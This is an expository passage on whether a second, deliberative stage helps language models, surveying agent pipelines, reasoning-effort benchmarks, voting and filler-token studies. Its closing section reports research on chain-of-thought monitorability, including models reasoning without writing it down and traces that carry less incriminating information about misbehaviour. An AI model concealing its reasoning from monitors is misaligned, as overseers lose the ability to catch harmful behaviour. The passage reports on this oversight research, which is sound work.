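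The fast style's advantage on common sense is weaker. With either method, the fast-style Llama beat the original model by at most 1.4 points, which could easily be chance. The large gap on StrategyQA is mainly because the slow style did badly there, and with SimPO the slow-style model scored 67.4, almost the same as the original. Many of the intuitive answers are also poor arguments, like the one about celebrities, so training a model to prefer them might damage its arithmetic even if it deliberated just as much.

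Neither model revises a first answer, so the study provides little evidence about the value of a second stage. It does show that a model's style can change gradually. When Ziabari and colleagues trained seven more models on mixtures of the two preferences, accuracy moved steadily from one extreme to the other, without the sudden jump that a switch between two separate mechanisms might produce.

### PRIME and its chain of agents

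A designer can also give a model different instructions for each stage without training it further. Developers usually call the role at each stage an agent. *PRIME* (Tran, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used Llama 3 models this way to answer medical questions and questions that require facts from several documents.

PRIME's quick agent breaks a question into smaller ones and answers them all in one response. A reflection agent then examines the response for contradictions, gaps and unsupported claims. If it finds no problem, the first answer stands. Otherwise it triggers six further agents:

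- The planning agent works out what information to look for.
- The search agent retrieves documents.
- The reading agent extracts the relevant facts.
- The hypothesis agent proposes an explanation for each possible answer.
- The integration agent compares these explanations with the facts.
- The decision agent chooses the final answer.

PRIME's slow agents start again from the original question instead of editing the quick answer.

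PRIME with the 70-billion-parameter Llama averaged 86.4 percent across three medical benchmarks, compared with 75.4 percent for the same model with an ordinary reasoning trace. Tran and colleagues also tested PRIME with various agents removed, using 250 questions from MedQA, one of the three benchmarks.

| Agents in use | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| Quick agent, and slow agents when triggered | 87.2 |
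| All slow agents on every question | 86.0 |
| Slow agents without reading | 84.8 |
| Slow agents without integration | 84.2 |
| Planning, search and decision only | 81.4 |
| Hypothesis and decision only | 80.6 |
| Quick agent only | 80.4 |

The slow agents raised the score by 6.8 points. But without documents, the hypothesis and decision agents alone did no better than the quick agent. The gain therefore depends heavily on extra information, which a first pass could also use. The closest control is MedRAG, a simpler system that retrieves documents before it answers. On the full MedQA test, a reasoning trace alone scored 76.5 percent, MedRAG 80.4 and PRIME 87.5. Retrieval doesn't seem to explain the whole difference, although PRIME's agents may also have found better documents.

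Adding the quick agent to the slow ones raised the score by only 1.2 points, or three questions out of 250. Its main benefit is saving computation on easy questions. Tran and colleagues didn't give the systems equal numbers of calls or tokens, but they plotted accuracy against tokens generated. With the larger Llama, a majority vote over several responses and a rival search system both used more tokens than PRIME and scored lower, so generating more text is not enough by itself to match PRIME's score. The token count leaves out the text that the agents read, which can be considerable for a system that retrieves documents.

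PRIME also depends on the reflection agent to detect mistakes. Tran and colleagues tested this on 500 questions from Amboss, a question bank for medical students, with 100 at each of five difficulty levels. The reflection agent triggered the slow agents for 12 of the easiest questions and 44 of the hardest. Of the 56 first answers it accepted at the hardest level, 36 were wrong. Across all 500 questions, it accepted 77 wrong answers. The slow agents correctly answered 69 percent of the questions they received, but the results don't include the quick agent's accuracy on those same questions, so it's unclear how many mistakes the slow agents corrected.

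Tran and colleagues found that the second stage also often kept its initial hypotheses when the evidence contradicted them, much as Meyer and Frederick's participants kept their answers to the bat-and-ball problem.

### MIRAGE and explicit rules

*A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization* (Noviello, Beger and colleagues, 2025) describes MIRAGE, which divides the work differently. The researchers tested it on SCAN, a benchmark in which a network must translate commands such as "walk right twice after turn left" into sequences of basic actions. The difficult parts of SCAN use familiar words in new combinations or require longer sequences than those in training.

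The part they call System 1 is a transformer with 1.19 million parameters that simplifies a command by one step. System 2 is a program that works out the grammar of the commands from examples and ranks its rules by priority. In the command above, "twice" has priority over "after", so the transformer first replaces "walk right twice" with a placeholder, P1. The next pass simplifies "P1 after turn left", and the process continues until only basic actions remain. Both parts contribute to every step, and the transformer never produces a complete quick answer for System 2 to correct.

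MIRAGE scored over 99 percent on every part of SCAN. An ordinary transformer did equally well on new commands similar to its training examples, but scored 13.6 percent on longer sequences and 0.4 percent when it had to use "jump" in new combinations. Adding MIRAGE's rules to the transformer's prompt barely helped.

The ordinary transformer learned complete translations from SCAN's own examples, whereas MIRAGE's transformer learned single steps from an endless supply of random grammars. The two systems therefore differ in training data and task as well as design. They also differ in the number of calls, since MIRAGE runs its transformer once for each level of nesting in a command.

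Noviello and colleagues carried out three ablations, two of which damaged the information that the transformer receives. Removing the ranking of rules lowered accuracy from 99.6 to 71.9 percent, because the system uses the ranking to select which part of an ambiguous command to simplify first. Introducing small errors into the rules lowered accuracy almost to zero. These two results show how much the transformer relies on correct rules, not whether it deliberates.

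The third ablation replaced the repeated steps with a single pass, and the system failed to generalise. This is the best evidence that serial computation matters here, and it fits the theory about fixed-depth transformers. But it doesn't show that the steps need a separate System 2 to control them. To test that, Noviello and colleagues would need to train one transformer on the same random grammars, give it the same ranked rules and let it write out each simplified command by itself.

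### A pipeline in which revision hardly mattered

The ablations of PRIME and MIRAGE removed information or steps along with deliberation. Moghe and Chin (2026) isolated revision much more cleanly in *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*. They tested DeepSeek V3.2 on the 400 public evaluation tasks, with its built-in reasoning turned off and without any training on ARC.

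In the pipeline, five explorer agents study a task's demonstrations and describe the patterns they find. Five definer agents read these descriptions, and each writes a program to transform the grids. The pipeline runs every program on the demonstrations and ranks the programs by how many they get right. It then merges programs that give the same test output and submits the two best outputs. If a program passes at least half of the demonstrations but not all, its definer sees the failures and gets one chance to revise it.

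The pipeline solved 57.50 percent of the tasks with revision. Removing revision lowered the score to 56.75 percent, a difference of three tasks, with a 95 percent confidence interval from a loss of 2.00 points to a gain of 0.25. Moghe and Chin calculated the score without revision from each definer's first program in the same run, so the first pass was identical in both conditions, which is rarely true when researchers remove a second stage and retrain.

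This test covers only a narrow kind of revision. A typical ARC task has about three demonstrations, so a program that passed only one didn't qualify for revision, nor did one that passed all three with the wrong rule. The pipeline also chose from five programs, so repairing one made no difference if another was already right. Moghe and Chin suggest that this choice already provided most of the benefit that revision could have added. If so, revision might matter more in a system with only one draft.

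Many drafts may also have been beyond repair. The definers tended to agree, so on most tasks either most of the five programs were right or none were. When the explorers had missed the rule, a definer could keep adjusting its program without ever finding it. In a second system, Moghe and Chin let the definers request new explorers and tell them which ideas had failed. The score rose by 9.75 points to 67.25 percent. On 31 of the 45 tasks that only this system solved, a winning definer had requested new explorers. But the second system cost about 2.5 times as much per task and allowed many more rounds of work, so the gain may come partly from extra attempts.

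Removing the definers' scratchpad, a tool for writing private notes before and between programs, had a much larger effect than removing revision. Without it, the pipeline solved 51.75 percent of the tasks, a loss of 5.75 points with an interval from 2.50 to 9.00. The cost per task also fell by 32 percent, from $0.25 to $0.17, because the model generated less text. Moghe and Chin acknowledge that the ablation can't separate the value of a private place for notes from the value of the additional tokens. A control would have to let the definers write equally long notes elsewhere, for example in the explanation that accompanies each program.

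The much larger gap between the pipeline and a single response has the same problem. The model solved 30.0 percent of the tasks, at $0.004 each, when it wrote its reasoning before giving a single answer. With one submitted answer, the pipeline solved 54.75 percent, at about 60 times the cost. Moghe and Chin credit most of this gain to the division of labour between agents, but they didn't compare the pipeline with a vote over about 60 single responses, which would have cost about the same.

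## The same language model with and without its reasoning

Moghe and Chin's pipeline differs from a single response in its prompts, tools, number of model calls and amount of generated text. Many current language models allow a cleaner comparison, because the same model can answer directly or write a reasoning trace first. The direct answer is the first pass, and the trace is the second stage. Both modes use the same weights, so extra parameters can't explain a difference in scores.

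### What the comparison leaves free

A reasoning trace adds computation, because the model makes another pass through its layers for every token. If the model scores higher with the trace, the reason may be that the steps happen in sequence, or simply that the model does more computation.

Training may also favour answering after a trace. Reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards these answers, so the model may have had little training in answering directly. As with distillation, further training on direct answers might close much of the gap.

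The prompt used to turn reasoning off can also affect the results. Researchers often insert an empty trace, or one containing only a sentence to mark the end of thinking. The model must then continue from text that may have been rare in its training data. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes models that often kept reasoning after being instructed to go directly to the final answer. Even a model that skips its trace can write out steps in its answer, so a model tested "without reasoning" is often still reasoning, but less.

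Some companies offer several levels of effort instead of an on/off switch. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Anthropic's effort setting influences how deeply a model reasons, but the model decides for each request when to think and how much. Researchers should therefore compare two settings across all the questions, rather than compare questions that got long traces with those that got short ones. A model that thinks longest about the hardest questions may get those wrong most often, even if thinking helps with all of them.

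### Scores at several levels of effort

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 recent models at high and low effort on 544 prompts that look easy. One prompt asks how many mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter in each word of a neon sign. People working alone and without tools got 91 percent of a sample of the prompts right. But the Google researchers kept only prompts that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong, so the exam concentrates on tasks that are difficult for such models.

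The prompts form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every prompt six times at each level of effort. Kelly and colleagues report the usual share of correct answers, but they give more weight to a much stricter score, the estimated chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total. If its errors were independent, a model that was right 99 percent of the time would pass 85 percent of the families, while one that was right 95 percent of the time would pass only 44 percent.

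| Model | Effort | Average thought tokens | Single answers right (%) | Strict score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Low | 14 | 94.9 | 74.3 |
| | Highest | 204 | 97.8 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Low | 787 | 96.9 | 86.8 |
| | Highest | 9,852 | 96.8 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Low | 29 | 90.9 | 63.1 |
| | Highest | 6,616 | 95.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Low | 125 | 91.0 | 65.5 |
| | Highest | 2,951 | 93.4 | 73.7 |
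| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Low | 32 | 79.3 | 35.3 |
| | Highest | 6,340 | 91.7 | 67.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Minimal | 0 | 55.0 | 8.0 |
| | Low | 1,000 | 81.3 | 36.6 |
| | Highest | 3,473 | 83.8 | 44.7 |

The companies count tokens differently, so these counts are comparable only within a company's own models. For GPT-6.2 Astra, the higher setting cut the share of wrong answers from 5.1 to 2.2 percent. Gemini 4 Neon was no more accurate when it wrote twelve times as many tokens. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the first 1,000 tokens added 26 percentage points to the share of right answers, and the next 2,500 added 2.5.

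"Low" effort evidently means different things in different models. At that setting, Gemini 4 Neon wrote 787 tokens and Gemini 4 Carbon only 29, which may partly explain why Carbon gained so much more from the higher setting. This can't be the whole reason, because Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model, wrote 752 tokens at low effort and still gained 31 points on the strict score at the highest effort.

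The gains also depend on the type of task. The second column of the next table gives the average gain in the strict score over all 18 models, calculated from Kelly and colleagues' results for each. The other columns show three of the models at low and then highest effort.

| Type of task | Average gain (points) | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical and algorithmic | 23.2 | 55.1 → 97.5 | 43.9 → 85.3 | 85.5 → 93.3 |
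| Reasoning and language | 17.5 | 63.1 → 83.7 | 34.5 → 78.1 | 88.9 → 83.7 |
| Spatial and positional | 14.7 | 67.9 → 73.1 | 22.1 → 56.8 | 50.4 → 62.4 |
| Vision | 3.8 | 66.8 → 69.9 | 35.9 → 55.7 | 62.1 → 47.9 |

Within these types, the models gained 26 points each on applying rules to symbols and on reordering or editing strings of text, but 2 points each on counting objects in a picture and on interpreting arrows and pointers. This roughly fits the theory about serial steps, since editing a string often means making one change after another, as with the row of cups. But the models also did far more calculation at the higher setting, and Kelly and colleagues had no control that used the extra calculation in another way.

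### Where extra reasoning adds little or does harm

A reasoning trace can only use what the model has taken from the picture. If the model has seen two overlapping keys as one, a longer calculation will start from the wrong count. This is a plausible explanation for the small gains on vision tasks, and the errors are consistent with it. Kelly and colleagues had Claude Fable 5.2 classify the models' wrong answers at their highest effort, and it attributed 73 percent to visual perception. The largest groups were misjudged positions, directions or paths (31 percent) and miscounted objects (23 percent). A second model chose the same cause for 84 percent of the failures.

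*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), another test of visual reasoning, found a similar pattern in 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models. Errors in perception accounted for 53 percent of the failures, and 41 percent came from failing to infer something the picture only implies, such as a person's intention or a hidden quantity. Errors in abstract reasoning accounted for 5 percent. These counts don't measure the effect of extra effort, but they suggest that better logic alone would fix few of the failures.

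Reasoning did improve some models' vision scores. Gemini 3.6 Flash's score on the vision families roughly doubled, from 14.9 percent with no thought tokens to 30.5 percent at low effort, but did not improve further at high effort (29.2 percent). Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 20 points between low and highest effort. Eight of the 18 models scored lower on vision at the higher setting, most of them by a point or two, which is well within the margin of error. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's 14-point fall is harder to attribute to measurement error, although one large fall among 18 models could also be chance.

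Reasoning also fails to correct some tempting wrong answers. In 8 percent of the wrong answers, the models solved a well-known puzzle instead of the altered version they were given, or accepted a false premise, even at their highest effort. People made a similar mistake when they still answered that the ball cost 10 cents after having time to reflect.

*AdaptThink* (2025) reports that thinking brought notable benefits only on challenging problems, and that on simpler ones, leaving the reasoning trace empty could improve accuracy and use less compute. The paper uses reinforcement learning to train a model to choose whether to think based on the problem's difficulty.

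Aیsecond stage can greatly lower a model's score when it fails to stop. An extreme case is Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model that Alibaba's Qwen team ships with its thinking mode off. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) reports that with thinking on, the model repeated itself until it hit a limit of 32,768 tokens on 93 percent of the MATH-500 problems, and it scored 7.9 percent. With thinking off and the same limit, it scored between 44 and 52 percent.

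In the experiment behind the article, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited 0.016 percent of the small model's weights. The share of problems on which the small model ran to the limit then fell to 33.1 percent, and its score with thinking on rose to 48.1 percent. The model had scored some 40 points lower with thinking on than with it off, but after the edit the two scores were almost the same. Neither comparison is strong evidence about deliberation, because a model can't use a trace it never finishes.

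### One long trace or many short answers

A model could use the computation that goes into a trace to generate several short answers and take a majority vote instead. Suppose it gets a yes-or-no question right 60 percent of the time without a trace. If it answers nine times independently, the chances of exactly five, six, seven, eight and nine right answers are 25.1, 25.1, 16.1, 6.0 and 1.0 percent, so the majority is right 73 percent of the time. A trace that uses as much computation as nine short answers must therefore beat 73 percent to show an advantage over repetition. If it uses as much as 25 short answers, it must beat 85 percent.

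Voting seldom helps this much in practice, because some questions are much harder for a model than others. Suppose a model is right 90 percent of the time on half the questions and 30 percent of the time on the other half, so its average is still 60 percent. Taking the majority of nine answers raises its accuracy to 99.9 percent on the easy half but lowers it to 9.9 percent on the hard half, and the average drops to 55 percent. Voting favors the most common answer whether or not it is correct, so a crowd voting on the bat-and-ball problem would choose 10 cents instead of the correct 5 cents.

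Voting works better on questions with many possible answers. If a model gives the right answer only 30 percent of the time, that answer will still usually win a large enough vote, as long as the mistakes are scattered so that no single wrong answer turns up more than, say, 10 percent of the time.

Kelly and colleagues' repeated runs show the most accuracy that could be gained by choosing among short answers, though the researchers did not test voting. The middle column of this table gives the chance that at least one of four low-effort answers is right.

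| Model | One answer, low effort | Any of four, low effort | One answer, highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 94.9 | 97.9 | 97.8 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 90.9 | 95.6 | 95.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 91.0 | 93.7 | 93.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 79.3 | 86.4 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (minimal effort instead of low) | 55.0 | 71.2 | 83.8 |

For the first three models, having a perfect judge pick the best of four low-effort answers would work about as well as taking one high-effort answer. At low effort, these models could already solve nearly all the prompts they solved at high effort, and the extra reasoning mostly made them solve those prompts more reliably. For the last two models, four low-effort answers would do worse than one high-effort answer even with a perfect judge. A majority vote would do worse than the judge for every model. However, four low-effort answers use far fewer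 thought tokens than one high-effort answer. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the four together take about 116 thought tokens, while one high-effort answer takes 6,616.

In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) compared models with and without their reasoning traces under controlled budgets. Their main model was a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces. To skip the trace, they filled it with a single sentence saying that the thinking was finished. (*AdaptThink* later simplified this by leaving the trace empty.) The model then no longer searched, backtracked or checked its work, but it still wrote out a solution step by step, so this was closer to a short second stage than to a pure first pass.

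With no limit on length, skipping the reasoning trace did not change the results on two collections of formal proofs and saved more than two-thirds of the tokens. On five other benchmarks in mathematics and programming, single answers were generally worse without the trace. When one correct answer among several attempts was enough, this gap closed as the number of attempts rose to 16 or 64, depending on the benchmark.

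Ma and colleagues then stopped both modes at the same number of tokens and forced a final answer. With about 700 tokens on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, the model scored 51.3 percent without its trace and 28.9 percent with it. With around 3,500 tokens, the model's single answers were better with the trace on most of the benchmarks they compared.

The result at 700 tokens is weaker evidence against deliberation than it appears, because the model had learned to write long traces and the limit cut off its search partway. A model trained to reason within 700 tokens might do much better. The experiment does show that spending tokens on a truncated long trace can work less well than spending them on a complete short solution.

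The paper also tests several ways of combining parallel answers. One is a weighted vote, which gives more influence to answers in which the model was more confident. In the table, both modes have the same limit on the length of each answer.

| Benchmark | Token limit | Trace | Any answer right | Majority vote | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 3,500 | Kept | 73.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
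| | | Skipped | 77.3 | 46.7 | 50.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 3,500 | Kept | 40.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| | | Skipped | 53.7 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 2,400 | Kept | 92.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 |
| | | Skipped | 95.0 | 77.5 | 85.0 |

Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so a lead of 3.3 points is one problem. The large gap between the fourth and fifth columns is more informative. On AIME 2024 without the trace, at least one attempt was right on 77 percent of the problems, but the right answer won the vote on only 47 percent. On many problems, the model's wrong attempts must have given the same answer, as in the hard half of the example above.

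A vote among short answers generated in parallel can also compete with a full, uninterrupted trace. On OlympiadBench, a harder set of mathematics problems, the vote scored 55.8 percent with a ninth of the delay of one full trace, which scored 54.1 percent. But the delay depends only on the longest of the parallel answers, not on the total computation. If more than about nine answers ran at once, together they used more tokens than the full trace.

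On formal proofs, short answers matched full traces with a quarter of the total tokens and a seventh of the delay. The Lean proof checker verifies each attempt, so no vote is necessary and a single success is enough. The case for short attempts is therefore strongest where a program can check the work. Without such a check, the right answer still has to be found among the wrong ones, and *Let Me Think!* argues that for some problems no practical number of short attempts will contain it.

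Ma and colleagues also tested an ordinary Qwen model with the same architecture that had not been trained on R1's traces. It did far worse than the reasoning model without its trace on both sets of proofs, both AIME sets and a programming benchmark. Training on long reasoning traces had apparently improved the model's short answers too, much as training with HRM's refinement loop improved its first round. Switching off the trace at test time does not remove that benefit, so comparing the model with and without its trace can understate what reasoning contributed to it.

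### Traces of the same length with different content

Researchers can also replace the text of a reasoning trace with a row of dots of the same length. If the model did as well with the dots, the gain from reasoning would come from the extra forward passes and not from what the model wrote. Researchers can give the dots to a trained model to test whether it can already use the extra passes, or train a model with dots to test whether it can learn to use them. These two tests have often given different results.

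In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic replaced a model's reasoning traces with dots and found that it did no better than when it answered directly. They also put a mistake into one step of a trace and let the model continue from there. The final answer often changed on algebra word problems but rarely on easy science questions, where the model had probably settled on its answer without needing the trace.

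A model can benefit from meaningless tokens if it is trained with them. In *Think before you speak* (2023), Goyal and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to read a few "pause" tokens before answering. When both its initial training and its later training on each task included these tokens, the model improved on eight of nine tasks. It gained 18 points on finding answers in a passage, 8 on common-sense questions and only 1 on school mathematics. This pattern makes sense if the pauses help the model look up and combine information but don't add sequential steps.

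Pfau, Merrill and Bowman made the same point with a cleaner task in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). One of their problems was to decide whether any three items in a list add up to zero. A network can check many triples at once, so the problem requires parallel computation more than depth. Small transformers learned to solve it when dots came before the answer, and failed without them. But they needed carefully designed training, in which some examples spelled out intermediate steps that could be done in parallel. Ordinary reasoning traces don't have this form, because each step builds on the one before.

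Newer models can use filler without special training. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt reported in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45 percent of a set of fairly easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately, and 51 percent when filler, such as a list of numbers, came before the answer. Repeating the problem several times had about the same effect. Because the filler was the same for every problem, the gain can't have come from the filler's content.

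The six-point gain is small compared with the 52 to 60 points that open models lost on MATH-500 when He and colleagues replaced their reasoning with filler. When each step needs the result of the last, filler cannot replace the reasoning trace, because the trace contains the results that later steps use.

Training on corrupted traces has given more puzzling results. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), Stechly and colleagues trained transformers from scratch to solve mazes, using the recorded steps of a standard search algorithm as the traces. They trained other models on mazes paired with traces from different mazes. These models solved about as many mazes as those trained on correct traces, and sometimes did better on unfamiliar kinds of maze. Even the models trained on correct traces often wrote an invalid trace followed by the right path.

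In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), Li and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on long reasoning traces. Using traces that ended in wrong answers lowered its accuracy by only 3.2 points, while shuffling or deleting steps did much more harm. The model seems to have learned from the examples how to try something, check it and go back, even when their answers were wrong.

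These studies changed the training data and then let each model write its own trace at test time, so they don't prove that the content of traces doesn't matter. A model that learned from wrong sums may still write correct ones. This objection is weaker for the maze study, because the traces had nothing to do with the problem. Those networks may have used the extra tokens as working space, or the traces may have served as useful extra training. Replacing a trained network's own trace with another one at test time would help to decide between these explanations.

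Current models, too, sometimes give final answers that don't match their reasoning steps. Kelly and colleagues found 132 cases in which a model, nearly always one of the smallest, made a mistake while carrying out a simple procedure on text. In 42 of these, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

### Reasoning that the model doesn't write down

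The first pass of language models is also improving. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, found that models reasoned better without a trace as the perplexity of the base model fell. The base model is the network after its initial training on text, and perplexity measures how uncertain it is about the next token. Perplexity equals e raised to the average loss, so a loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of 7.4, about the same uncertainty as choosing among seven equally likely tokens. A loss of 1.9 gives 6.7.

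Some changes to the architecture also improved unwritten reasoning. Wang, Low and colleagues were mainly interested in oversight, because developers read traces to catch harmful behavior and can't read reasoning that a model doesn't write down. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can make a model better at controlling what its trace contains. They expect traces to become less useful for oversight as models become more capable.

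Draganover's post on the forum LessWrong, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), also reports a strong correlation between the perplexity of base models and what the finished models can do without a reasoning trace. The correlation can't isolate the cause, because models with lower perplexity usually also have more parameters and more training. The cause matters less for the question of what a second stage adds, because in any case models become able to do tasks without a trace that once needed one.

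Kelly and colleagues' results give some idea of how far the boundary has moved. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, was right 87.2 percent of the time at its highest effort, using an average of 1,653 thought tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 94.9 percent of the time at low effort, using an average of 14. The newer model may well be larger, and neither token count includes steps in the visible answer. Still, testing GPT-5.6 Sol with and without its trace would evidently not have shown how much reasoning a later model needs for these prompts.

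The second stage may also no longer be limited to the trace. The LessWrong post cites a report in The Information that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which repeats some of its layers before it produces each token. *astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on the model, quotes OpenAI's finding that the model's traces contain less incriminating information about misbehaviour than those of earlier models. This could be because the model thinks more without writing it down, or because it writes more selectively.

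In Kelly and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra scored 91.7 percent on the mathematical and algorithmic families at low effort, with an average of 65 thought tokens across the whole exam, and 92.5 percent at the highest effort. If the model is looped, as reported, it could be doing more serial computation inside each token, so the small difference doesn't show that these tasks need little of it. Turning off a looped model's trace still leaves the loop, which is also a second stage. To compare such a model with an ordinary transformer, researchers would have to count layers and operations as well as tokens, as they do for HRM and TRM.
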